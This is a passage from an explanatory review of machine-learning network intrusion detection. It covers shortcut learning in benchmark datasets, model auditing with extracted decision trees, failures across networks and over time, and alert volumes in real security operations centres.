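On Engelen and colleagues' repaired version of CIC-IDS2017, one comparison detected the DDoS attack almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack flow a higher score than a randomly chosen benign flow, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averaged rules reached 0.999 for DDoS, 0.998 for password guessing and 1.0 for the botnet. Denial-of-service and web attacks were somewhat harder to detect, at about 0.97.

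Better records and a stricter split make Campos's 0.949 on corrected data a more reliable measurement, but the task may still be easy because the attacks differ so plainly from the traffic of 25 simulated users. The comparison with D'hooge and colleagues is indirect, since they used a different repaired version of the data and tested each type of attack separately.

The simple rules were less effective on more varied data: when D'hooge and colleagues combined DDoS traffic from three datasets, the averaged rules' AUROC fell to 0.842. They had also removed more of the suspicious features from the combined data, so variety may not explain the whole drop. On CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, the rules did no better than guessing because attack and benign flows have almost the same values on the few available features. A very hard dataset is not necessarily better, since D'hooge and colleagues argue that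 even a sophisticated model would fail on these two.

### Extracting a decision tree from a trained model

Simple baselines show that shortcuts exist, but not whether a particular detector uses them. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee to investigate this. The program produces a small decision tree that imitates a trained model, so that an expert can read the model's most common decisions. It works as follows:

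1. Trustee runs the model on its training data and records the model's answers, which replace the true labels.
2. It takes a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and trains a decision tree to reproduce those answers.
3. It finds examples on which the tree and the model disagree, adds more copies of them to the data and trains another tree. After typically 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that imitates the model best.
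4. It prunes this tree to the few branches that handle the most examples.
5. It repeats the whole process, typically ten times, and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree imitates the model, and is usually the tree's F1 score with the model's answers treated as correct. An expert then has to judge whether the tree's branches make sense. A suspicious branch is a reason to run a new test, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding no suspicious branches does not prove the model trustworthy.

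High fidelity also does not guarantee that the tree shows which inputs the model relies on. In one case, a neural network distinguished traffic that passed through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic, and the tree imitated it perfectly using only three bytes of each input. Yet when Jacobs and colleagues altered those bytes, the network's F1 stayed at 0.955, because it could use other bytes instead. F1 fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes. Those 128 bytes were mostly headers, whose layout differed between the two types of recording, so they gave the network many shortcuts equivalent to the one the tree had correctly identified.

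### Heartbleed flows from a closed connection

Jacobs and colleagues first reproduced a random forest with excellent scores on CIC-IDS2017, including perfect precision and recall for Heartbleed. A Heartbleed attacker sends a server a short message that claims to be much longer, and a vulnerable server pads its reply to the claimed length with data from its memory. A natural sign of the attack is a reply much larger than the request.

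The full decision tree had 899 nodes, so Jacobs and colleagues kept only its three main branches. The first split separated Heartbleed from everything else by the size of the server's largest packet. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. This worked because the attacker had kept the same connection open between requests, as seen in the recordings, which made these flows unusually long.

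Jacobs and colleagues then produced 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack program. The only change was that they closed the connection after the server had leaked its data. The packet sizes stayed about the same, but the flows were much shorter, and the random forest missed all 1,000 of them.

The 1,000 flows all repeat one variation, so they don't amount to 1,000 separate tests. The forest was also trained on only eight original Heartbleed flows, and its perfect score was based on three test flows. The experiment discredits that score but provides little evidence about attacks with thousands of examples in the dataset. The same tree provides limited evidence about some of those attacks, since it used destination ports 21 and 22 to identify password guessing against two login services.

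### nPrint and the time-to-live field

The nPrint model, which takes the individual bits of packet headers as input, had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. Trustee's tree relied mainly on bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through. The sender's operating system sets the starting value, and each router subtracts one.

In CIC-IDS2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so their packets had passed through different numbers of routers, each of which lowers a packet's time-to-live (TTL) value by one. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which sets the initial TTL to 64, while the DDoS traffic came from Windows 8.1, which sets it to 128. Two bits of the TTL field were enough to pick out the DDoS attack. On a real network, legitimate traffic also arrives from outside and from many operating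 systems.

The model did not depend on TTL alone. Jacobs and colleagues removed TTL and other prominent fields one after another, retraining the model each time, until only the optional TCP fields remained. F1 was still 0.990. With 4,480 features and such uniform traffic, the model could nearly always separate the classes using the remaining features.

They then tested the original model on traffic from the campus of the University of California, Santa Barbara. For about 12 hours, they collected traffic and ran Suricata on it to obtain labels. The test set had similar numbers of denial-of-service flows, port scans and flows without an alert:

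| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (no alert) | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 |

The average F1 was 0.282, slightly worse than guessing at random among the three classes. The model recognised port scans by their lack of a second packet, because most scans in its training data had only one packet. Most scans on the campus network had a second packet, in which the scanner cancelled the connection.

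Some flows without a Suricata alert may have been malicious, and some alerts may have been false, so the test measures agreement with Suricata's hand-written rules. Such errors could change the figures, but they are unlikely to explain why the model labelled none of the 1,344 flows correctly.

### Kitsune and a packet count

Mirai is malware that infects smart devices and uses them to flood other machines with traffic. Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune, their packet-by-packet anomaly detector, on a recording of Mirai spreading through a small network. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) plots the number of packets in this recording over time. The number rose sharply when the attack began after 74 minutes, and all benign activity seemed to stop at the same time.

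They therefore tried a detector that only counts packets in a sliding ten-second window. It uses the boxplot method, a standard way to find outliers. The detector finds the range that holds the middle half of the counts from a benign period, then extends it by one and a half times its width on each side. If the middle half lay between 100 and 140 packets, for example, the detector would flag any window with fewer than 40 or more than 200.

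| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, 115 features | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count with boxplot | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Jacobs and colleagues found the same dependence by slowing down attack traffic. The tree that Trustee extracted from Kitsune relied on packet counts over short and long periods, with older packets given less weight. They then limited the packets per second in part of the recorded attack by spreading out the requests that infected devices send to find others on the local network. As the rate fell, Kitsune's anomaly scores dropped into the range for benign traffic. Some benign packets also had unusually high scores, possibly because they share running statistics with the altered packets.

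Kitsune may still be useful despite both results. A slower scan is a weaker attack, and Kitsune's other tests include attacks that change timing more than volume. Arp and colleagues say that their experiment does not show that a packet count would detect Mirai in practice, or that Kitsune would miss other attacks. The experiment does undermine the Mirai recording as evidence that an intrusion detector needs 115 features and a set of neural networks.

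### Ten common pitfalls

The Kitsune test was one of four case studies with which Arp and colleagues illustrated a list of ten pitfalls. They had also checked how often these occurred in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third could settle disputes. The percentages count only papers in which the reviewers judged a pitfall fully present:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
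|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | No realistic test or discussion of practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The chosen scores hide important errors | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | No comparison with simpler or established methods | 20% |
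| Inappropriate threat model | No account of attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | Wrong or unstable labels affect the results | 10% |
| Biased parameters | The researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

Every paper had at least three pitfalls, each fully or partly present. Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping 73%. The papers cover many security topics, including malware and software flaws, so the percentages are not estimates for intrusion detection alone. Some figures are probably too low, because many papers left out the details needed to check for shortcuts, data snooping or tuning on the test data.

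Arp and colleagues also surveyed 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed, and 49 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work, and all accepted that at least one pitfall might apply. Of the respondents, 92% thought that lab-only evaluation was common in the field. Authors who welcomed the criticism may have been more likely to reply.

### Pre-trained traffic models

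Pre-training on large amounts of unlabelled traffic could in principle make a model less dependent on one small test network. Willinger and colleagues, several of whom had developed Trustee, included two models pre-trained this way, ET-BERT and YaTC, in their 2025 audit. They looked for reproducible papers that reported near-perfect scores, and found eight papers with nine models. The other seven models included nPrint, Kitsune and the Heartbleed classifier.

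They call a model credible if it also works in new settings and people understand how it makes its decisions. None of the nine met that standard. In every case, they traced the problem to the way researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. They also report that the latest transformer models for network traffic are just as prone to such problems as older designs.

The audit gives less detail about the pre-trained models than Jacobs and colleagues gave about the older ones. It does not identify the cues that ET-BERT or YaTC relied on, and it tested both as general traffic classifiers, not as attack detectors. The sample is not representative, because Willinger and colleagues searched informally and kept only reproducible work. They note that a decision tree cannot adequately imitate every complex model, although this limitation would make Trustee more likely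 to miss a real shortcut than to report a false one.

Zhou and colleagues' tests on TLS 1.3 traffic also support this conclusion, since ET-BERT did far worse than a random forest. But pre-training improved their own model in the medical-device test. The audits therefore cast doubt on particular published models and scores more than on pre-training in general.

### What a benchmark can still show

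Researchers still need fixed datasets, because they can compare two detectors fairly only on the same data, and nobody can record exactly the same traffic twice. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that many datasets lack official training and test sets, so teams create their own and their results are not comparable.

A benchmark can show whether one change to a detector helps, if everything else stays the same and the difference exceeds the normal variation between training runs. D'hooge and colleagues recommend that developers put as much effort into tuning a strong conventional model, such as XGBoost, as they put into the new detector. If one threshold or a packet count does as well as the new detector, results on that dataset cannot justify the extra complexity.

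The way researchers divide the data determines what a score measures. With a random split, it measures how well a model recognises more flows from the campaigns it was trained on. If the dataset contains several campaigns of the same attack, researchers can hold some out to test the model on new instances of that attack. Campos recommends grouping flows by campaign or by time, reporting recall for each attack and testing on more than one dataset. The official test sets of UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD (a revised version of KDD'99) are also harder than random splits, which D'hooge and colleagues attribute to attacks that do not appear in the training sets.

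Benchmarks are also useful for finding specific weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues exposed a weakness in a detector with a perfect score by making a single change to the Heartbleed attack. This was possible because the data, code and attack program were public. Developers can use the same method before publication by changing an attack's duration, packet rate or source operating system and measuring recall again.

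False-positive rates are harder to generalize to real networks. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of the traffic from 25 simulated users may wrongly flag a much larger share on a network with thousands of people and hundreds of programs. A larger sample from the same simulation would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still apply only to those 25 users.

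## Tests on other networks, later traffic and unseen attacks

After a developer trains a detector, the network, the date and the attacks can change. Testing on a random split of one dataset does not measure the effect of any of these changes. Researchers have tested each one, but the tests often introduce unintended changes too. For example, a dataset from another network may also come from different measuring software.

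### Swapping two public datasets

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained three conventional models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from smart and industrial devices, then swapped the datasets. The two share only seven features: each flow's duration, protocol and service, and the bytes and packets in each direction. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset, using all of that dataset's features, had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. Results were far worse when models were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

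| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Random forest | 38.1% | 38.1% | 62% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Logistic regression | 77.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Naive Bayes | 25.9% | 5.4% | 2% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 39.5% | 52.7% | 84% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 38.2% | 46.5% | 76% |
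| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Naive Bayes | 36.6% | 3.0% | 4% |

In both directions, the random forest flagged a larger share of benign flows than of attack flows, which is worse than guessing. Logistic regression, which computes a score from a weighted sum of the features, flagged almost every record in TON_IoT. Its results there seem good because about 78% of the records are attacks.

The drop from 95.1% or 99.8% overstates the effect of the new network, because the models also had fewer features in the tests across datasets. Preprocessing may have contributed too. Hossain and colleagues turned protocol and service names into numeric codes and rescaled the other features, but don't say whether the two datasets shared the same codes and scales. If TCP had the code 3 in one dataset and 7 in the other, a model trained on the first would get the wrong protocol code for every TCP flow in the second.

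### From one industrial network to two others

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested models small enough for cheap industrial hardware. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, which covers 14 types of attack on a test network of smart and industrial devices. They then applied the models unchanged to Gotham 2025, which contains traffic from 104 devices, and to WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control test network.

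To make the datasets compatible, they reduced each record to 16 yes-or-no inputs: four TCP flags, four protocol categories, and four port categories for each end of the connection. All four models had an F1 of 0.97 on held-out traffic from Edge-IIoTset. On samples with the natural share of attacks, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham (10.6% attacks) and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL (7.3% attacks). The false-positive rates are again calculated from the published scores:

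| Model | Gotham: recall | Gotham: false-positive rate | WUSTL: recall | WUSTL: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.7% | 57% | 97.6% | 99% |
| Simple neural network | 58.2% | 36% | 74.3% | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 45.5% | 39% | 72.6% | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 61.2% | 34% | 66.5% | 99% |

The decision tree's high recall on WUSTL is worthless because it also flagged nearly all benign traffic. On Gotham, three of the models still separated attacks slightly from benign traffic, but they raised far too many false alerts to be usable.

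Part of the failure comes from the port shortcut described earlier. Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with broad categories to avoid it, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential input was whether the destination port was missing, which was true of 40.5% of attack records in the training network but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

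The WUSTL test also changed more than the network, because its dataset has no TCP flags and Hakim and colleagues filled in zeros. Real TCP packets nearly always have at least one of the four flags set, and some scans deliberately send packets with none, so the zeros alone may have made traffic look suspicious.

Hakim and colleagues also tested the models on samples they describe as balanced, and WUSTL then appeared easier than Gotham. But the published scores imply that attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL sample and only about 10% of the Gotham sample. F1 rises with the share of attacks even if a detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, so the change in ranking is weak evidence of which network is harder.

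### Earlier studies and training on several networks

Earlier studies found similar results. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) compared four classifiers on four datasets. Hakim and colleagues report that nearly perfect scores within a dataset fell to chance level across datasets, and that Cantone and colleagues attributed this to anomalies in particular datasets. Campos's transfers between the 2017 and 2018 networks and the campus test of nPrint, both described earlier, also produced large drops.

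One remedy is to train on several networks. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) combined five datasets of smart-device traffic. A neural network trained on all five had an F1 of 0.83 on other traffic from the same datasets. When one dataset was left out of training, its F1 on that dataset averaged only 0.56. A version that received only the dataset's name and the device type, with no traffic, had an F1 of about 0.60 on the combined data and an AUROC of 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing. The share of attacks differs between datasets, so the F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.60 are not strictly comparable, but 0.56 is weak evidence that the network learned anything useful for the omitted dataset.

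Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, advise against moving a whole trained model to another network because networks vary too much. Their framework, XeNIDS, takes benign traffic only from the network where the detector will run and adds attacks from other networks, so an organisation can train a detector on attacks it has never suffered. They tested it with random forests, 12 flow features and six datasets. Most detectors did poorly against attacks from other datasets, but adding those attacks to the training data could strengthen the detectors.

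Borrowing traffic from another network creates its own risk. If all the benign traffic comes from one network and many of the attacks come from another, a model can learn to tell the networks apart. It will score well on test data with the same division, but it may miss the same attacks when they occur locally. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend follow-up checks, including real attacks against the deployed detector.

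Training on labelled local traffic is the more direct remedy, and Hakim and colleagues tested it on Gotham. With 14,805 labelled examples, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 examples but fell to 0.43 with 14,805. The simple neural network improved only from 0.26 to 0.29, and the convolutional network did not improve. The comparison favours the tree because Hakim and colleagues retrained it on the old and new data together, but gave the neural networks only a few extra rounds of training on the new data. The examples also included attacks on Gotham, and an organisation that has just installed a detector would rarely have labelled attacks on its own network.

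### The same packets in different flow software

A flow record depends on both the traffic and the exporter, the software that groups packets into flows. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of one exporter that records durations in milliseconds and another that uses seconds. Differences in where exporters split a connection into separate flows are harder to spot.

In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024) took the packet recordings behind parts of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 and converted them into flow records again. They used HERA, a program that runs the exporter Argus and, in this study, started a new record after 60 seconds. The original CIC-IDS2017 has records longer than 100 seconds, so a connection with one record there could be split into two in the new version.

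| | Original flows | HERA flows |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15: all flows | 1,140,045 | 777,096 |
| UNSW-NB15: "generic" attacks | 180,076 | 11,468 |
| UNSW-NB15: random forest macro-F1 | 49.4% | 60.5% |
| CIC-IDS2017: all flows | 1,668,530 | 1,381,043 |
| CIC-IDS2017: Hulk floods | 231,073 | 161,225 |
| CIC-IDS2017: random forest macro-F1 | 84.2% | 98.4% |

Pinto and colleagues interpret the higher scores as better generalisation, but they trained and tested each model on flows from the same source. The random forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 rose from 77.9% to 97.7%, but the share of benign flows also rose, from 78% to 93%, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The features in the two versions of CIC-IDS2017 are only roughly equivalent.

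The study shows that a score depends on the exporter and its settings as well as on the model. It does not show how much recall a model loses when it is trained on flows from one exporter and then run on flows from another, which is the question that matters most to an operator.

### Ten years on one internet link

Researchers need recordings made over a long period in one place to isolate the effect of time. Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023), in *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, used daily 15-minute recordings from a link between Japan and the United States, covering 2007 to 2016 and containing more than 28 billion flows. They trained a random forest on data from January 2007 and tested it on every later month.

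Recall fell by 20% within a month and by half within five months. By May 2015 it was 7%. The share of benign flows that the model classified correctly declined slightly until 2011 and then rose. Viegas and colleagues attribute the rise to a scan of the entire IPv4 address space that began to cross the link in September 2011.

These figures are hard to interpret because the labels come from a combination of unsupervised anomaly detectors, not from people investigating the 28 billion flows. The fall in recall therefore measures how quickly the random forest stopped agreeing with those detectors, which may differ from how quickly its recall of confirmed intrusions would fall. An international link also carries a more varied mix of traffic than one company's network.

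Viegas and colleagues then varied how often they retrained the model during 2016. Retraining at least every three weeks improved accuracy, while longer intervals all gave similar, lower results. With weekly retraining, the average of the model's accuracy on anomalous flows and its accuracy on benign flows was 87%. The researchers had labels for every flow from the start, but staff running a detector would have to store and label new traffic for each round, then retrain and test the model.

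Some networks change more slowly. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected two months of traffic from a company's network and found that 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, about 3%, had shifted in the second month. If staff labelled 12 flows an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed for checking alerts, the shifted flows would take about 113 hours and the full sample about 3,600. Software that could reliably pick out the flows that need new labels would therefore save a lot of work.

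### Detecting drift without labels

Drift can take two forms. If *x* stands for a flow's features and *y* for its label, the probability of seeing both together is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*).

P(*x*) changes when the traffic changes, for instance when a company adopts a new video-call program. P(*y* | *x*) changes when the same kind of traffic becomes more or less likely to be malicious, for instance when intruders start using a remote-management tool that only administrators used before. Software without labels has only *x*, so it can miss a change in P(*y* | *x*) entirely.

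Zha and colleagues' system, DriftXpert, looks for changes in *x*. Its detector is a neural network whose inner layers convert each flow into a shorter list of numbers. DriftXpert groups the lists from the training period into clusters and sets a normal range for each. It then compares the shares of new and old flows that fall outside that range. In the company's most affected cluster, 1,926 of 10,326 new flows (18.7%) fell outside, compared with 39 of 4,265 old ones (0.9%), a ratio of about 20. The method needs no labels at this stage and no archive of old traffic.

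The drift detector is less reliable at identifying which flows have changed. When Zha and colleagues simulated a change in one part of the traffic, such as a single type of attack, macro-recall was 84% but macro-precision was only 50%. Macro-precision is the average of the share of flows marked "changed" that really had changed and the equivalent share for "unchanged". Zha and colleagues explain that few flows had changed, so the "unchanged" share must have been close to 100%. For the average to be 50%, the "changed" share must have been close to zero. Nearly all the flows marked as changed were therefore false alarms, so the base-rate problem also applies to drift detectors. In a test where the whole traffic mix changed, macro-recall and macro-precision were both about 82%.

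A model can also forget old patterns when it learns new ones. Zha and colleagues tested three versions of their detector on earlier and more recent traffic from the company:

| Version | New traffic: recall | New traffic: false-positive rate | Old traffic: recall | Old traffic: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old traffic only | 89.1% | 1.6% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Trained on new traffic only | 96.4% | 0.8% | 83.9% | 29.1% |
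| Updated by DriftXpert | 98.1% | 0.8% | 96.1% | 19.9% |

Without an update, the model still caught 89% of attack flows in the new traffic, so drift did far less damage here than on the international link. DriftXpert improved recall on both sets, by nine percentage points on the new traffic, but it wrongly flagged a fifth of the old benign traffic, six times as much as before the update. An operator would have to weigh the better recall against the extra false alerts, which matter if old patterns return, as they would with a quarterly backup.

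### Attack families left out of training

Zaro tested detectors on unseen types of attack within the same network. He removed duplicate flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and grouped the attacks into six families. For each family in turn, he trained the detectors on benign traffic and the other five families, then measured how much of the missing family they caught. He repeated this with five random samples of the data. He set every detector's threshold aiming for 1% false positives.

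He compared four supervised classifiers: a random forest, XGBoost, a 1D-CNN (a neural network that slides small filters along the list of features) and an FT-Transformer (a transformer that treats each feature as one item in a sequence). He also tested two anomaly detectors. The table gives recall:

| Attacks | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
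| Known families | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Unseen: denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Unseen: DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Unseen: port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Unseen: password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unseen: botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
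| Unseen: web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of unseen families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

All four classifiers caught the unseen DDoS attack, probably because it resembles the denial-of-service floods that remained in training. When the classifiers were instead trained on DDoS and tested on denial-of-service flows, the resemblance helped only the tree ensembles, and the neural networks missed about 96% of the flows.

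Detection rates varied widely between the five runs behind each average. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port-scan flows in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. Whether a detector recognises a new attack can therefore depend on which flows happened to be in the training sample. The botnet and web-attack figures are especially uncertain because each run had only 221 botnet and 32 web-attack test flows.

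The anomaly detectors did worse than the classifiers on average, even though they are meant to catch new attacks. They ranked attacks above most benign traffic, with average AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. But with false positives limited to 1%, an attack has to look more unusual than 99% of benign flows, and ordinary traffic contains many odd but harmless connections. XGBoost had the same problem with unseen port scans, catching only 10% of them despite an AUROC of 0.949.

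Zaro also tried to make the classifiers recognise unfamiliar traffic by training them to identify the attack family and flagging any flow they classified as benign with low confidence. Average recall on unseen families rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest.

On the corrected 2018 dataset, the random forest caught 83.3% of unseen attack families on average, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%. The tree ensembles caught all the password guessing, which they had mostly or partly missed in the 2017 data, but port scans and web attacks remained hard to detect. An earlier study by Sarhan and colleagues, which Zaro summarises, also found that classifiers detect most unseen attacks but fail on certain groups.

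### Altered attacks and new attacks

Some researchers slightly alter known attacks and use them as a substitute for new ones. Zaro, who originally planned to do this, changed features that an attacker could influence, such as packet sizes and timing, typically by no more than a factor of about two. Under the most effective of these changes, the random forest and XGBoost still caught 99.7% of attack flows, the FT-Transformer 94.6% and the 1D-CNN 90.9%. Depending on the model, this was 24 to 72 percentage points higher than its average recall on unseen attack families.

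The likely reason is that an altered flow stays close to the original attack, while a new attack may have different features. Resistance to alteration is also an unreliable guide to choosing a model. XGBoost and the random forest were equally resistant, but the random forest caught almost twice the share of unseen families. Hakim and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a small test with 100 records per model. The simple and recurrent neural networks were among the best on Gotham, but their accuracy fell to about 6% when an attacker could alter the records.

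Zaro's test may still be easier than detecting a real new attack. The unseen families came from the same test network as the training attacks, and often from the same machines. His features include the initial TCP window, which partly reflects the sender's operating system. A classifier could have recognised the attacking machines by such traces, which an attacker with different equipment would not leave.

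New legitimate programs also cause errors, and they probably appear on most networks more often than new types of attack. Viegas and colleagues tested both on a network they controlled. A random forest missed 68% of the attack traffic when they introduced new types of attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of the benign traffic when they introduced new services. New content on familiar services made little difference. Zaro measured his 1% false-positive rate on benign traffic from the same five days as the training data, so his tests did not measure how many extra alerts a new program would cause.

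## Measurements and trials in working networks

A working network carries traffic that no test network reproduces, including traffic from the kinds of unfamiliar but harmless programs that the detectors in the previous section misclassified. Few organisations let researchers study their detectors' alerts. Some have shared alerts from hand-written rules, which show how much work a SOC has before it adds a learned detector. Others have tried learned systems, although two of the best-documented analyse logs instead of network traffic.

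### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a nine-member security operations centre (SOC). Zeek, a free network monitor, raised the alerts using rules that the SOC maintains. The study therefore describes the conditions a learned detector would face but does not measure how well one would perform.

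The data cover 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap in late 2020. Zeek raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day before the gap and 24,965 after it. In the second period, a router automatically blocked the addresses behind 44.9% of the alerts. That left 13,764 a day, or about 1,500 for each member of the team even if everyone worked every day.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause:

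| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The middle two figures are minimums. An alert counted as a failed attempt only if the router had blocked the traffic and the alert had no known harmless explanation. Two SOC analysts helped write deliberately cautious filters to find the benign triggers. The unknown alerts could include more failed attempts and benign triggers, as well as attacks that nobody noticed.

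The 0.01% figure comes from only three attacks, one of which caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, fewer than one alert in a million would have belonged to a successful attack. The share of alerts is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because it depends heavily on how many alerts each intruder triggers.

Some benign triggers are easy to remove. About 2.55 million were reports that logging had failed, which a simple filter can discard. Another 2.69 million came from security tests by outside companies working with the SOC, mostly scans for a widely publicised software flaw. Removing others requires local knowledge that nobody had written down. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

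These alerts also complicate training. Failed attempts and authorised scans look malicious, so labelling them benign would teach a classifier to ignore real scans, but labelling them malicious would produce more alerts that nobody needs. Yang and colleagues recommend that datasets separate successful attacks from both failed attempts and benign triggers, which public benchmarks generally do not do.

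AI agents used by staff may be a new source of harmless activity that triggers alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a contributed article, gives a security vendor's figures for 16.9 million alerts from many companies. The vendor attributes about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, to AI tools and agents, and says the number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and create network tunnels, as intruders do. The vendor classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as real security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as attacks. The vendor classified the alerts itself, and many of them concern activity on individual machines that a network sensor would not record.

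### Successful attacks without an alert

Eleven attacks on the supercomputing centre succeeded during the four years. Zeek's alerts revealed seven of them. In the other four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account and then stolen credentials or data, sent phishing emails or used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Users reported two of these, and other people or tools found the other two.

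Most of the useful alerts concerned what intruders did after they got in. At 3:42 a.m. one day in November 2021, an attacker found a database account with no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the server. The break-in triggered no rule. The first alert came when the server began scanning 250 outside machines, and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11 a.m. An intruder who had not scanned other machines might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

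A learned detector watching the same traffic would also have trouble with such cases, since a login with a stolen password can look like any other login. Even a foreign address is weak evidence at this centre, because researchers connect from all over the world. In response to one of the missed attacks, the SOC wrote a rule for cryptocurrency mining, which later caught another case.

Yang and colleagues also looked for ways to separate successful attacks from other alerts. They gave each machine a daily score that was higher if it had rare types of alert, and three attacks with enough data all had unusually high scores. Such scores might help analysts rank alerts. But the researchers chose the measures that best distinguished the attacks, and three attacks are too few to estimate how many harmless machines an analyst would have to check.

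### Rule tuning and DeepCASE

Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, counted about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents at two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. A minority of the rules caused most of the alerts. The count includes alerts from rules the SOC had switched off for being too noisy, so its analysts had fewer to deal with.

Switching off or narrowing noisy rules is called tuning. Another option is to let a model sort the alerts. DeepCASE, a well-known system of this kind, considers each alert together with the earlier alerts about the same machine:

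1. A neural network learns to predict an alert from the ones before it, and estimates how relevant each earlier alert was.
2. The program groups similar sequences of alerts into clusters.
3. An analyst examines a few sequences from each cluster and labels the cluster.
4. A new alert receives the label of the nearest cluster. If it is too far from every cluster, contains an unfamiliar type of alert or leaves the network unsure, an analyst has to judge it.

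In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested how ruleset tuning affects DeepCASE. They used 24.5 million alerts that Suricata had raised at an educational institution over five weeks. There had been no real incidents, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts. They then removed alerts from noisy rules, using filters that the SOC had introduced later and a stricter version of those filters.

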